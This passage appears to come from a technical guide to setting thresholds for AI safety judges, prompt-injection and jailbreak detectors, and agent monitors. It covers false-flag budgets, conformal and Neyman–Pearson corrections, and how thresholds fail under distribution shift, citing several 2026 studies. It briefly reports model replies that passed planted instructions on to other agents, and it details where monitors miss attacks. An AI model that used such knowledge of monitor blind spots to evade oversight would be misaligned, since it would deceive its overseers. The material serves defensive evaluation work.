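$$\hat\tau = \min\{\tau \in \mathcal{T} : \widehat{\text{FPR}}(\tau) \le \alpha_{\text{stat}},\ \widehat{\text{KK}}(\tau) \le \alpha_{\text{KK}}\},$$

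where $\mathcal{T}$ is a list of 1,183 candidates, FPR is the alarm rate on streams from one known method and KK is the rate on streams that switch between known methods. Neither rate can increase as the threshold goes up, so the proof still applies. With limits of 3.1 and 5.2 percent, the search gave a threshold of 2.386, at which the alarm rates on the validation streams were 0.5 and 5.0 percent. The second limit determined the threshold, and most of the first went unused.

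The same experiments show the value of removing high benign scores. The monitor raises an alarm only after several consecutive readings above the threshold, which screens out isolated spikes. When Qian and colleagues required more consecutive readings, lower thresholds became feasible and the monitor detected more of the new attack methods:

| Consecutive readings required | Lowest feasible threshold | New methods detected | Average delay in prompts |
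|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.541 | 42.8% | 8.6 |
| 3 | 2.386 | 46.7% | 8.9 |
| 4 | 2.234 | 52.1% | 10.0 |

### When the only feasible threshold flags nothing

A 5 percent budget on Oh's 45 real calibration tracks allows two false flags. For CLAM, one of the four detectors, the only threshold within that budget was the next representable number above 1.0, so CLAM must have given its top score of 1.0 to at least three real tracks. At that threshold it flagged nothing. At its default threshold of 0.5, it caught 88.9 percent of the AI-generated test tracks but also flagged 94.2 percent of the real ones.

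Oh reports CLAM's calibrated threshold as 1.0000. Using that rounded figure would flag every track with the top score, so evaluators should store thresholds at full precision.

Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, faced the same problem with fraud checks for AI agents that make payments. They simulated shopping sessions from the statistics of a real payment service, and their system gave each session a risk score. The system sent sessions above one threshold to review and blocked those above a higher one. They fitted both thresholds on attack-free training traffic, with budgets of 10 percent of honest sessions for review and 1 percent for blocking.

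So many honest sessions shared the highest risk score that the only cut-off keeping the block rate strictly under 1 percent lay above every score and would have blocked nothing. Srivastava and Paul therefore let the block rate exceed its budget and reported rates of 0.9, 1.9 and 1.5 percent in three independent runs. They didn't make the same exception for the review threshold, because a review rate below the budget only lowers recall. The review rates were 6.5, 7.6 and 7.2 percent.

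A result at 1.9 percent shouldn't appear in a comparison at 1 percent, because it has nearly twice the intended rate of refusals, even if the evaluator publishes the overshoot so readers can judge it. The evaluator could instead raise the budget openly, look for a finer score or report that the system has no usable threshold at 1 percent.

Recall also rose unevenly with the budget. When Srivastava and Paul refitted the system to review budgets of 1, 5, 10 and 20 percent, it caught 26, 44, 44 and 69 percent of the attacks. Raising the budget from 5 to 10 percent did not increase recall, perhaps because the scores were coarse.

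Even with finer scores, the lowest feasible threshold can't separate harmful and benign items that look alike. In the benchmark, dishonest sellers charged 15 to 70 percent more than the quoted price, but 14.6 percent of honest purchases also cost at least 15 percent more than quoted. With a 10 percent budget, the price check allowed increases of up to 45 percent, and the system caught only 3 percent of the overcharging.

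The rule doesn't count the cost of false flags within the budget. Srivastava and Paul assumed that a human review cost $1, while the median payment in their study was $0.007. Under that assumption, running the system on the test traffic cost $138, including $123 for reviews, to protect $18 of payments. The lowest feasible threshold uses as much of the budget as the scores allow, so the operator should set the budget at a false-flag rate it can afford to reach.

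### Maximising F1 within the budget

Some protocols keep the budget but choose the threshold within it that has the highest F1, a score that false flags also lower. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, did this for an LLM judge that decides whether messages and records in a multi-agent system disclose a private detail. Using 299 labelled cases, 32 of them leaks, they tried thresholds from 0.35 to 0.95 in steps of 0.01 and kept the one with the highest F1 among those with a false-flag rate under 5 percent.

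The budget of 13 false flags on the 267 harmless cases had no effect on the result, because no threshold in the range produced more than three. The choice therefore depended only on F1, which peaked at 0.923 for thresholds from 0.35 to about 0.60, and Ogundoyin and Ikram chose 0.50. No calibration case scored between 0.35 and 0.50, so 0.35, the lowest threshold they tried, would have given the same result on these cases. The lowest threshold within the budget may be below 0.35, where the judge might also have caught the two leaks it missed, with at most ten more false flags.

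Because F1 changes with the share of harmful items, the threshold it favours can change too. The table gives judge A's F1 at each feasible threshold, first for the 100 harmful and 200 benign items above and then for traffic in which 1 percent of items are harmful:

| Threshold | F1, one third harmful | F1, 1% harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.798 | 0.274 |
| 7 | 0.732 | 0.335 |
| 8 | 0.573 | 0.342 |
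| 9 | 0.358 | 0.257 |
| 10 | 0.165 | 0.165 |

The threshold with the highest F1 is 6 in the first case and 8 in the second, so recall falls from 71 to 41 percent even though the judge's scores haven't changed. An evaluator who wants fewer false flags because harm is rare can instead lower the budget to 1 percent, which also gives a threshold of 8 but makes the reason for it visible.

Other protocols choose the threshold that maximises F1, without a false-flag budget. *AgentRedBench* (2026), which tests attacks on AI agents connected to business software, sets its detector's threshold at the highest F1 on validation data and then freezes it. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) does the same with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and benign classes. It also reports recall at fixed false-flag rates, but takes those figures from the ROC curve, so they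 generally correspond to thresholds other than the frozen one.

Another common method is to choose the threshold that maximizes the Youden index, which is recall minus the false-flag rate. *CrisisFake* used this method for a second set of thresholds, with which a Llama model acting as judge caught 99.7 percent of AI-written posts but also flagged 99.8 percent of human-written ones.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) concludes that F1 at a fixed threshold "measures threshold placement, not detection quality", and reports recall at a 5 percent false-flag rate instead. To find injected instructions, its detector splits a document into windows (overlapping or adjacent stretches of text) and flags the document if any window's score reaches the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, recall was close to 1 almost everywhere, but the false-flag rate rose with document length. If each window has a 1 percent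 chance of a false flag, independently of the others, a document with 402 windows has a 98 percent chance of at least one. As with responses checked sentence by sentence, the evaluator should calibrate the threshold on the highest window score in each benign document.

### When the highest threshold is right

If high scores mean "safe", the judge flags items at or below the threshold. A very low threshold then flags nothing, and the highest threshold within the budget catches the most harmful items. *CrisisFake* multiplies the scores from the Binoculars detector by −1 because Binoculars gives machine-written text low scores. A high score then means "AI-written" for every detector, so the same rule applies to all of them. This is less error-prone than keeping two versions.

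The highest qualifying threshold is also the right choice when the evaluator sets a minimum recall. If judge A must catch at least 60 percent of harmful items, every threshold up to 7 qualifies, and 7 has the lowest false-flag rate, at 2 percent. The proof is the same as before, with the benign and harmful items swapped.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of formal guarantees for guard models, includes a perfect-recall threshold equal to the lowest score of any known harmful item. Any higher threshold would miss that item. Perfect recall is guaranteed only on the harmful items already collected, and one item mislabelled as harmful with a very low score could make the judge flag nearly everything.

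A minimum F1 works in a similar way. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tests prompt-injection detectors on harmless texts that contain security vocabulary, and looks for the lowest false-flag rate on these texts at which overall F1 is still at least 0.95. False flags never increase as the threshold rises, so the highest threshold that meets this condition gives the lowest rate. For three detectors, the lowest rates were 22.6, 24.1 and 27.7 percent. Higher thresholds would have reduced their false flags further, but none of the three could reach 10 percent without its F1 falling below 0.95.

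Choosing the highest threshold that meets a minimum recall or minimum F1 makes sense because those requirements rule out thresholds that are too high. The same rule doesn't suit a false-flag budget, which rules out only thresholds that are too low.

### Common errors

If the evaluator gets the direction of the scores wrong, the judge flags the items it scored as safest. An AUROC well below 0.5 suggests this mistake but doesn't prove it. In *CrisisFake*, 12 of 15 off-the-shelf detector set-ups fell below 0.5 even though the direction was fixed in advance, because they tended to rate AI-written posts as more human than the human ones. Reversing the scores after seeing such a result would fit the detector to the test data. It's better to settle the direction beforehand, using the judge's documentation and a few obvious cases.

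A threshold can lose recall or exceed the budget if calibration uses "at least" and the live system uses "greater than", or the reverse. Suppose the evaluator calibrates judge A with "at least 6" but the live system flags scores greater than 6. The system then flags only items that score 7 or more, and recall drops from 71 to 60 percent. In the reverse case, "greater than 5" is within the budget, but a live system that flags scores of at least 5 exceeds it, with a false-flag rate of 6 percent. The difference rarely matters for scores with many distinct values, unless many of them are exactly 1.

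Setting the threshold at the 95th percentile of the benign scores can exceed the 5 percent budget when scores tie. Judge A's eighth- to twelfth-highest benign scores are all 5, so the 95th percentile is 5, and a threshold of 5 flags 6 percent. Interpolation can exceed the budget even without ties. For 210 different benign scores, the default method in NumPy, a Python library, returns a number between the 12th- and 11th-highest. A threshold there flags 11 items, one more than the budget allows.

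A fixed grid of candidate thresholds can be too coarse or too short. In an earlier round of the *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* experiments, the calibrated threshold was 0.99998. Every threshold from 0 to 0.99 would have produced more than the three false flags allowed, so a search in steps of 0.01 would have left only 1.0. Qian and colleagues found no feasible threshold for two variants of their monitor that used unadjusted distances as scores, which they attribute to the range of candidates they had fixed in advance. Using the observed scores as candidates avoids both problems.

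**Keeping the last value that passes.** A loop that runs from low to high and overwrites its answer whenever a threshold passes returns the highest passing threshold. For judge A that is 10, where recall is 9 percent. The loop should return the first threshold that passes or, if it runs from high to low, the last one that passes before the first failure.

The evaluator can quickly catch this last error and most problems with grids by lowering the chosen threshold to the next benign score below it and counting again. The false-flag rate should now exceed the budget. For judge A, lowering the threshold from 6 to 5 raises the rate from 3.5 to 6 percent, so 6 passes the test. Lowering it from 10 to 9 raises the rate only to 0.5 percent, so a search that returned 10 chose too high a threshold.

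## Allowing for a small benign sample

A threshold that flags 5 percent of the benign calibration items will usually flag a different share of new benign items, even from the same source, because the threshold depends on which items were sampled. With a few hundred benign items, the difference can be several percentage points. A larger sample reduces this difference but doesn't correct for new items coming from a different source.

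### How far the true rate can be from the budget

A threshold's true false-flag rate is the share of all the benign items the source could supply that the threshold would flag. An evaluator can't observe this rate directly but can calculate how it varies from one calibration set to the next.

Suppose a judge gives continuous scores, so no two benign items tie, and the evaluator draws *n* benign items independently. The threshold goes just above the (*k*+1)th-highest score, and the judge therefore flags *k* of them. Now replace each item's score with the share of all benign items that score higher. A random benign item has a 10 percent chance of being in the top tenth, a 20 percent chance of being in the top fifth and so on, so these shares are uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the judge's score distribution looks like. The true false-flag rate *R* is the share belonging to the (*k*+1)th-highest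 score, which makes it the (*k*+1)th-smallest of *n* uniform random numbers. That quantity follows a Beta distribution:

$$R \sim \text{Beta}(k+1,\ n-k), \qquad \text{mean} = \frac{k+1}{n+1}, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{(k+1)(n-k)}{(n+1)^2(n+2)}.$$

The true rate exceeds a budget *a* only if *k* or fewer of the calibration items came from the top share *a* of the benign population. Each item does so with probability *a*, so the number that do is binomial:

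$$P(R > a) = P(\text{Bin}(n,a) \le k) = \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}a^j(1-a)^{n-j}.$$

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) derives the same Beta distribution from the ranks of the scores. If scores tie, the true rate tends to be lower than the Beta distribution implies, so the formulas still give a safe upper limit.

With 200 benign items and a 5 percent budget, *k* is 10. The expected true false-flag rate is 11/201, or about 5.5 percent, because the 200 scores divide the scale into 201 gaps, a new benign item is equally likely to fall into any of them, and 11 of the gaps lie above the threshold. The standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, and nine in ten calibration sets give a rate between roughly 3 and 8 percent. The chance that the true rate exceeds the budget is 58 percent.

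With 1,000 items and *k* = 50, the expected rate is 5.1 percent and the standard deviation is 0.7 points, but the chance of exceeding the budget is still 54 percent. More data makes the overshoot smaller but not much rarer.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed this in a simulation in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*. They generated 1,000 data sets of 1,000 items each, with about half the items in the class whose false flags they wanted to limit. For each data set, they took the lowest threshold that flagged at most 5 percent of that class. Only about half of the thresholds had a true false-flag rate of 5 percent or less, which fits the 55 percent chance of exceeding the limit that the formula gives for 500 benign items. About half of the thresholds chosen by five-fold cross-validation, which averages the rate over five parts of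 the data, also exceeded the limit.

### Where to cut between two scores

With 200 benign items, a threshold anywhere in the gap between the 11th- and 10th-highest benign scores flags the same 10 benign items. Raising it from the bottom of the gap to the 10th-highest score lowers the expected true rate from 11/201 to 10/201, just under 5 percent. It also lowers the chance of exceeding the budget from 58 to 45 percent. Tong and colleagues point out that a threshold between two observed scores has a true rate between the rates at those scores, so a midpoint gives an intermediate result.

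A threshold at the top of the gap between the two benign scores at the edge of the false-flag budget misses any harmful item that scores inside the gap. The gap holds about 0.5% of benign traffic with 200 calibration items and 0.1% with 1,000, so where the threshold sits within it soon stops mattering as the calibration set grows. For a small set, the top of the gap is the better default.

### The conformal correction: within budget on average

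Conformal prediction gives almost the same threshold through a different derivation, and its guarantee also holds when scores are tied. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, traces the general method to two papers from 1999. He credits Papadopoulos and colleagues (2002) with the "inductive" version that applies here, which sets calibration items aside and needs less computation.

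For a new item with score *s*, the evaluator calculates

$$p = \frac{(\text{benign calibration items with score} \ge s) + 1}{n+1}$$

and flags the item if *p* is at most the budget. With 200 calibration items and a 5 percent budget, this means flagging an item only if no more than nine calibration items score as high or higher. In practice, the evaluator can place a fixed threshold just above the 10th-highest benign score.

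The proof assumes only that the new benign item and the calibration items are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new item is then equally likely to have any rank among the 201 items, so its chance of ranking in the top ten is 10/201. Ties can only make a flag less likely. The method needs at least 19 benign items for a 5 percent budget and 99 for a 1 percent budget, because with fewer, *p* can never be low enough to flag an item.

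For continuous scores, a threshold at the 10th score and one just above it give the same true rate, and differ only in whether that one calibration item is flagged. With ties, the true rates differ because a threshold at the 10th score flags every item with that score.

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the evaluator might have drawn, so thresholds that are too high in some draws balance those that are too low in others. An evaluator has only one set, and with 200 items there is still a 45 percent chance that its threshold gives a false-flag rate above the budget.

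### The Neyman–Pearson correction: within budget with 95 percent confidence

An operator who has promised customers a rate below 5 percent will care about the particular threshold in use. Tong and colleagues address this case. Their method takes its name from the Neyman–Pearson approach to statistical testing, which limits one kind of error and then minimises the other. The evaluator picks a tolerance δ for the chance of exceeding the budget, usually 5 percent, and allows the largest number of calibration flags that satisfies

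$$P(\text{Bin}(n,a) \le k) \le \delta.$$

For 200 items and a 5 percent budget, the probability is 2.6 percent at *k* = 4 and 6.2 percent at *k* = 5. The judge may therefore flag four calibration items instead of ten, and the threshold goes just above the fifth-highest benign score. For 1,000 items, the limit is 38 instead of 50.

Even a threshold above every calibration score can fail the condition if the set is too small, because all *n* items may by chance have missed the top 5 percent of the benign population. That happens with probability 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5 percent at 59 items. The general minimum is

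$$n \ge \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-a)},$$

or 299 items for a 1 percent budget. Tong and colleagues give two more minimums, but the printed values are swapped. By their formula, a 10 percent budget with 95 percent confidence needs 29 items, and a 5 percent budget with 90 percent confidence needs 45.

The loss of recall depends on how steep the judge's ROC curve is near the budget. The table uses the distributions from Tong and colleagues' simulation, in which benign and harmful scores are normal with means of 0 and 2, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1. Recall is calculated at the expected true rate.

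| Benign items | Rule | Calibration items flagged | Expected true rate | Chance of exceeding 5% | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | No correction | 10 | 5.5% | 58% | 65.5% |
| 200 | Conformal | 9 | 5.0% | 45% | 63.8% |
| 200 | Neyman–Pearson | 4 | 2.5% | 3% | 51.5% |
| 1,000 | No correction | 50 | 5.1% | 54% | 64.2% |
| 1,000 | Conformal | 49 | 5.0% | 48% | 63.9% |
| 1,000 | Neyman–Pearson | 38 | 3.9% | 4% | 59.4% |

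The conformal correction lowers recall by less than 2 points with 200 benign items and by almost nothing with 1,000. The Neyman–Pearson correction lowers recall by 14 points with 200 items and by about 5 with 1,000, so an operator who needs its stronger guarantee has a good reason to collect more benign items.

When scores are coarse, a correction may leave the threshold unchanged or move it by a whole step. The invented judge A, which rates items from 0 to 10, flags seven of its 200 benign items at a threshold of 6 and four at a threshold of 7. The conformal rule leaves the threshold at 6, with 71 percent recall. The Neyman–Pearson rule moves it to 7, where recall is 60 percent.

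For a research comparison of judges, the conformal threshold is usually enough, since nobody is relying on any single judge to stay below 5 percent. The Neyman–Pearson threshold suits a live filter with a firm limit on false flags. Its guarantee assumes that the benign items are independent draws. Messages from the same user may be related, so 200 messages from 20 users contain less information than 200 from 200 users. An evaluator who trains a judge, such as a probe, has to keep the judge's training items out of the calibration set.

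### Two other guarantees

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits the gap between the observed and true share of items above a threshold, for all thresholds at once. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, apply it to detectors that learn only from safe text and flag whatever looks unusual. They offer it as a possible way to set a threshold in deployment and did not use it in their experiments. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true rate is at most

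$$\text{calibration false-flag rate} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

At 95 percent confidence, the added margin for 200 items is 9.6 points, so the inequality can't certify a 5 percent budget even for a threshold that flags nothing. That would take at least 738 items. With 1,000, the margin is 4.3 points and the judge may flag at most seven calibration items, while the Neyman–Pearson rule allows 38. In the simulated example, recall would fall from 59 to about 34 percent.

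The DKW margin is so wide because it is the same at every threshold, including those that flag half of all items, where random variation is greatest. The binomial formula uses the smaller variation near a 5 percent flag rate. With DKW, an evaluator can choose the false-flag budget after seeing all the scores, but this doesn't help an evaluator who fixed the budget in advance.

Learn-then-Test, a method by Angelopoulos and colleagues (2025), treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, describe a version that tests the candidates in a fixed order. Adapted to a false-flag budget, it works as follows:

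1. List the candidate thresholds without looking at the calibration set, from the highest to the lowest.
2. For each candidate, count the benign calibration items it flags, *k*, and calculate *P*(Bin(*n*, *a*) ≤ *k*). A low value means that so few flags would be unlikely if the true rate were over the budget.
3. Accept the candidate if the value is at most δ, and move to the next. Stop at the first failure.
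4. Use the lowest accepted threshold.

The chance that any accepted threshold has a false-flag rate above the budget is at most δ. The test in step 2 is the Neyman–Pearson condition, so with 200 benign items the procedure stops at the first candidate that flags more than four of them. Apart from differences within a single gap between scores, the procedure can't give a lower threshold than the Neyman–Pearson rule, and it may give a higher one if the candidate list is coarse. The list also has to come from somewhere other than the benign sample. Messoudi and Mansar built theirs from scores on separate data.

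Learn-then-Test is more useful for error rates that can both rise and fall as the threshold increases, because counting down from the highest benign score gives no guarantee for them.

### How often uncorrected thresholds fail

Messoudi and Mansar measured one such error rate, the false omission rate. In safety tasks, it is the share of harmful items among those a system allows. In document filtering, it is the share of relevant documents among those the system discards. Tightening a budget for this rate lowers the threshold, so a safety filter blocks more benign items, whereas tightening a false-flag budget has the opposite effect. The false omission rate also depends on how common harmful or relevant items are in the data.

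The study covered moderation, prompt injection, unsafe agent behaviour and document filtering, with six data sets and calibration sets of 250 to 1,051 items. Messoudi and Mansar set budgets from 5 to 50 percent and compared three ways of choosing a threshold for each of 47 combinations of model and data set:

| Method | Settings with a measurable result | Over budget on the test set |
|---|---|---|
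| Trust the score as a probability | 250 | 105 (42.0%) |
| Pick a threshold within budget on the calibration set | 209 | 108 (51.7%) |
| Learn-then-Test at 90% confidence | 153 | 12 (7.8%) |

The second method exceeded the budget by an average of only 1.2 points, counting settings within budget as zero, but the largest excess was 8.6 points. At a 5 percent budget, it went over in 19 of 23 settings. Learn-then-Test never exceeded the budget, though it found an acceptable threshold in only 10 of the 47 combinations. These counts compare observed test rates with the budget, so some of the failures and successes may be due to chance in the test set.

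Certification also reduced usefulness. For the guard model Qwen3Guard on WildGuardMix, a collection of safe and harmful prompts, the uncorrected 5 percent threshold let through 72.9 percent of benign prompts, and the test error rate among accepted prompts was 6.2 percent. Learn-then-Test lowered the error rate to 3.3 percent but let through only 42.7 percent of benign prompts.

*False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) found similar failure rates in an audit outside language models. The audit covered detectors of faulty machine sounds and AI-generated images that can decline to answer, with thresholds meant to limit the error rate among the inputs they accept. On synthetic data with 200 calibration items, thresholds that kept this error rate within 5 percent in calibration exceeded 5 percent on the test set in 49 to 73 percent of trials, depending on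 how common errors were. The test sets had 5,000 items, so chance variation in them explains little of this.

Zhou and Wang's corrected thresholds never exceeded the budget in the synthetic trials, but with a 5 percent budget they accepted less than 1 percent of inputs. This is partly because the correction divides δ by the number of candidate thresholds, to guard against one passing by chance. With this division, even the exact binomial limit needs 149 accepted items with no errors to certify a 5 percent budget. The simpler Hoeffding bound needs 1,520 because, much like DKW, it does not account for the low variance of small rates.

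A false-flag budget doesn't need a correction for searching over many thresholds. The false-flag rate never rises as the threshold goes up, so before seeing any scores, the evaluator can choose which rank among the benign scores will set the threshold. Dividing a 5 percent tolerance by 200 thresholds would needlessly reduce the number of flags allowed on 200 benign calibration items from four to zero.

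### Checking the threshold on separate items

The realised false-flag rate on the held-back benign items is a fair estimate of the true rate, because those items had no influence on the threshold. But the test set also has sampling error. *Conformal prediction for full and sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2026) describes the combined effect of calibration and test sampling as a binomial count whose probability follows a Beta distribution, and reports that the binomial part becomes negligible only with about a million test items. For an uncorrected threshold from 200 calibration items, the observed rate on another 200 has a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, so a test result of 3 or 8 percent does not indicate a problem.

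The evaluator should report a confidence interval with the realised rate. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval contains the true rates under which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low. These are its 95 percent limits for two invented results:

| Benign test items flagged | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 200 | 7% | 3.9% to 11.5% |
| 70 of 1,000 | 7% | 5.5% to 8.8% |

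Only the first result is compatible with a true rate of 5 percent. Recall also needs an interval. If judge A flags 71 of 100 harmful items, its true recall could be from about 61 to 80 percent.

Showing that a judge is within budget takes stronger evidence than a lack of proof that it is over budget. To conclude with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 5 percent, the evaluator can accept at most four flags on 200 test items or 38 on 1,000, the same limits as in the Neyman–Pearson rule. A judge with a true rate of 2.5 percent passes only 44 percent of the time with 200 items, but more than 99 percent of the time with 1,000.

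Vovk notes that the guarantee from a calibration set and the bound from a held-out test set have nearly the same form. An evaluator with few benign items could therefore use them all to set a Neyman–Pearson threshold and rely on the calculated guarantee. It's still worth holding some back, because the calculation can't reveal a reversed score, a rounding error in the stored threshold or duplicated items. If the evaluator changes the threshold because of the test result, those test items have become calibration items, and testing the new threshold requires fresh ones.

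### Trying many judges or prompts

If each judge has a 95 percent guarantee of staying within its false-flag limit, confidence that all of them do can be lower. With ten judges, the chance that at least one exceeds its limit could be as high as 50 percent. It would be 40 percent if each judge had a 5 percent chance of exceeding its limit and their errors were independent.

The problem is worse when the evaluator tries ten prompts for one LLM judge and keeps the one with the highest recall. Among prompts of similar quality, that one tends to be a prompt whose threshold happened to come out too low. Suppose ten equally good prompts each have an uncorrected threshold set from a separate sample of 200 benign items. If recall is measured precisely, the prompt with the highest recall also has the highest true false-flag rate, which averages about 8 percent across repeated samples. The effect would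 usually be smaller for prompts that share a calibration set, because their thresholds tend to be off in the same direction.

The Bonferroni correction divides the tolerance by the number of judges or prompts. With ten, each gets a tolerance of 0.5 percent, which allows two flags on 200 benign items instead of four, or 32 on 1,000 instead of 38. The minimum calibration set grows from 59 to 104 items. The correction remains valid when all the judges use the same calibration items, and it covers whichever judge or prompt the evaluator picks. The number of prompts must include every one the evaluator tried, even those abandoned.

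The alternative is to choose the prompt on one set of benign items and calibrate only that prompt on another. With 1,000 benign items and ten prompts, the two approaches give nearly the same expected true rate. Calibrating all ten prompts on the full set gives 3.3 percent for each. Choosing on 500 items and calibrating the chosen prompt on the other 500 allows 16 flags and gives 3.4 percent. The second approach doesn't depend on how many prompts the evaluator tried, so it is safer when nobody recorded that number.

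Neither approach corrects the winner's recall, which is likely to be too high because the winner was selected on it. The evaluator should measure recall again on harmful items that were not used in the selection.

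## Which benign items to calibrate on, and when to recalibrate

A false-flag rate describes a judge and a benign population together, so a large calibration set from the wrong source gives a precise answer to the wrong question. The email classifier in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, which flags replies that closely match retrieved records, shows how much the population matters. At its default threshold of 0.5, it flagged these shares of legitimate replies written by the model GPT-6 Luna:

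| Task | Replies flagged | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary acknowledgment | 0 of 48 | 0% |
| Paraphrase | 2 of 48 | 4% |
| Reuse of a template | 31 of 48 | 65% |
| Word-for-word quotation | 37 of 48 | 77% |

The overall rate is the average over the kinds of benign item, weighted by how common each kind is:

$$\text{false-flag rate} = \sum_g w_g \times \text{false-flag rate}_g,$$

where $w_g$ is the share of benign items of kind *g*. The test set had equal shares, which gives 36.5 percent. In an invented mailbox where 97 percent of replies are acknowledgments and each of the other kinds makes up 1 percent, the same classifier at the same threshold would flag 1.5 percent.

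### Ordinary, curated and dangerous-looking prompts

Evaluators of safety judges mostly draw their benign items from three kinds of source:

| Benign items | Examples | Question they answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user traffic | A service's own logs, ToxicChat, WildChat | How many harmless messages will the judge flag in use? |
| Curated instructions | Dolly, Alpaca | Does the judge leave tidy, plainly harmless requests alone? |
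| Harmless prompts that look dangerous | XSTest, OR-Bench | Does the judge react to alarming words or to harmful intent? |

A live filter needs a threshold set on ordinary traffic, preferably its own. Public collections of real users' prompts are the next best choice, but their labels need checking. WildChat's benign labels, for example, are assigned automatically.

XSTest has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. OR-Bench also has safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. A judge will usually flag a larger share of these safe prompts than of ordinary traffic. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes on the activations of open-weight LLMs and set each threshold to flag 1 percent of the benign prompts in a safety dataset.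 One probe, on Mistral-7B, flagged 5.3 percent of XSTest's safe prompts.

An evaluator who calibrated to a 5 percent false-flag rate on XSTest would therefore get a higher threshold than ordinary traffic requires, and would lose recall without benefiting most users. It's better to set the threshold on ordinary traffic and report the XSTest rate beside it. The two rates can also change independently. When Shire and Kim replaced Phi-3-mini with Phi-3.5-mini and kept the same probe and threshold, the false-flag rate on ordinary benign prompts from the dataset rose by only about 17 percent, while the rate on XSTest's safe prompts more than doubled.

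On some services, ordinary prompts look dangerous. A forum for security researchers or an advice line about drug use should calibrate on what its own users write, even if most of it would look to another company like prompts from XSTest.

### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Tehabsim and colleagues tested how thresholds set on curated prompts perform on real ones. They ran five jailbreak detectors on four LLMs. Four of the detectors use a model's internals, and the fifth, a simpler one, uses perplexity (how surprising a text is to a language model). For each of the 20 combinations, they set the threshold to flag 5 percent of 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions that people wrote for training LLMs. They then applied that threshold to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat.

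On held-out Dolly prompts, the MTK detector's false-flag rate on Llama-2 stayed close to 5 percent. On ToxicChat, its rate was between 11.6 and 27.2 percent, depending on the LLM. Setting the threshold on separate ToxicChat prompts instead brought the rate close to the budget:

| LLM | False-flag rate on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | False-flag rate on ToxicChat, ToxicChat threshold | Mean recall, ToxicChat threshold |
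|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 23.6% | 5.4% | 57.0% |
| Llama-3 | 11.6% | 3.2% | 74.2% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 4.8% | 60.8% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 4.2% | 55.4% |

Recall fell sharply after recalibration. With the Dolly thresholds, MTK had caught 96.5 percent of attacks on Llama-2 and 93.3 percent on Llama-3, averaged over the twelve attack families. The linear probe lost 20 to 36 percentage points of recall on the four LLMs. But the earlier, higher recall depended on false-flag rates far above 5 percent, so recalibration mainly removed recall that the detectors had never achieved within the budget. An evaluation on Dolly alone would have shown the high recall with a false-flag rate of about 5 percent, a combination no user of the detector would see.

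The small size of the calibration set explains little of the excess. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that chance alone should rarely push the false-flag rate above about 9 percent, and most combinations exceeded that. When they calibrated MTK on equally small samples from ToxicChat, the rate stayed below the one the Dolly threshold produced. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations exceeded 5 percent, and removing prompts with explicit jailbreak wording made little difference.

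Part of the problem for MTK and the probe was that the calibration data resembled their training data. Both learn from 800 benign reference prompts, 300 of them from Dolly. The calibration set excluded those exact prompts, but the other Dolly prompts were similar to them and scored lower than real users' messages, which made the threshold too low. This similarity can't be the whole explanation, because the perplexity detector uses no reference prompts and still flagged 12.2 to 17.4 percent of benign ToxicChat prompts.

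A mismatch can also make the threshold too high. With HiddenDetect, another detector, the threshold set on Dolly flagged only 2.6 percent of ToxicChat on Mistral. Recalibration raised the detector's recall from 3.7 to 9.4 percent.

Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though even between those two the match was not exact. A new service without logs could therefore start with a public collection of real prompts and recalibrate once it has its own traffic.

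### When the test items look similar but aren't

Much smaller differences between populations can make a threshold unreliable. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, a threshold that produced no false flags during calibration flagged 15 of 192 new replies from GPT-6 Luna (7.8 percent) and 69 of 192 from GPT-6.1 Sol (35.9 percent). The new set had the same four tasks in the same proportions, and only the request templates and source-record format had changed. Because both changed together, the experiment can't show which one mattered.

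In an earlier round, the calibration and test replies shared templates, and the calibrated threshold produced no false flags in the test. A random split of one dataset would have been falsely reassuring in the same way. The classifier also missed more at the higher threshold. Of 19 Luna replies that passed a planted instruction on to later agents, it caught 11 at 0.5 and only one at the calibrated threshold.

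*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* tested transfer between two benchmarks with seven models that read both images and text. The thresholds came from the training part of UnsafeBench, a set of labelled images with about 4,800 safe ones, so sampling error was small. The table shows averages over the seven models for a 5 percent budget:

| Score | False-flag rate, UnsafeBench test | False-flag rate, HoliSafe-Bench |
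|---|---|---|
| Average over 15 prompt wordings | 6.0% | 17.4% |
| Wording with the best probability estimates | 5.4% | 17.4% |
| Wording with the highest recall within the budget | 5.9% | 16.2% |

Probability calibration did not help. With calibrated scores, the false-flag rate on HoliSafe-Bench was 17.4 percent for the average over 15 wordings and 19.5 percent for a single wording. Calibration fitted on UnsafeBench can't account for where HoliSafe-Bench's safe items score. Some of the increase may also come from a difference in task, since HoliSafe-Bench pairs each image with a text query that the prompts had to mention.

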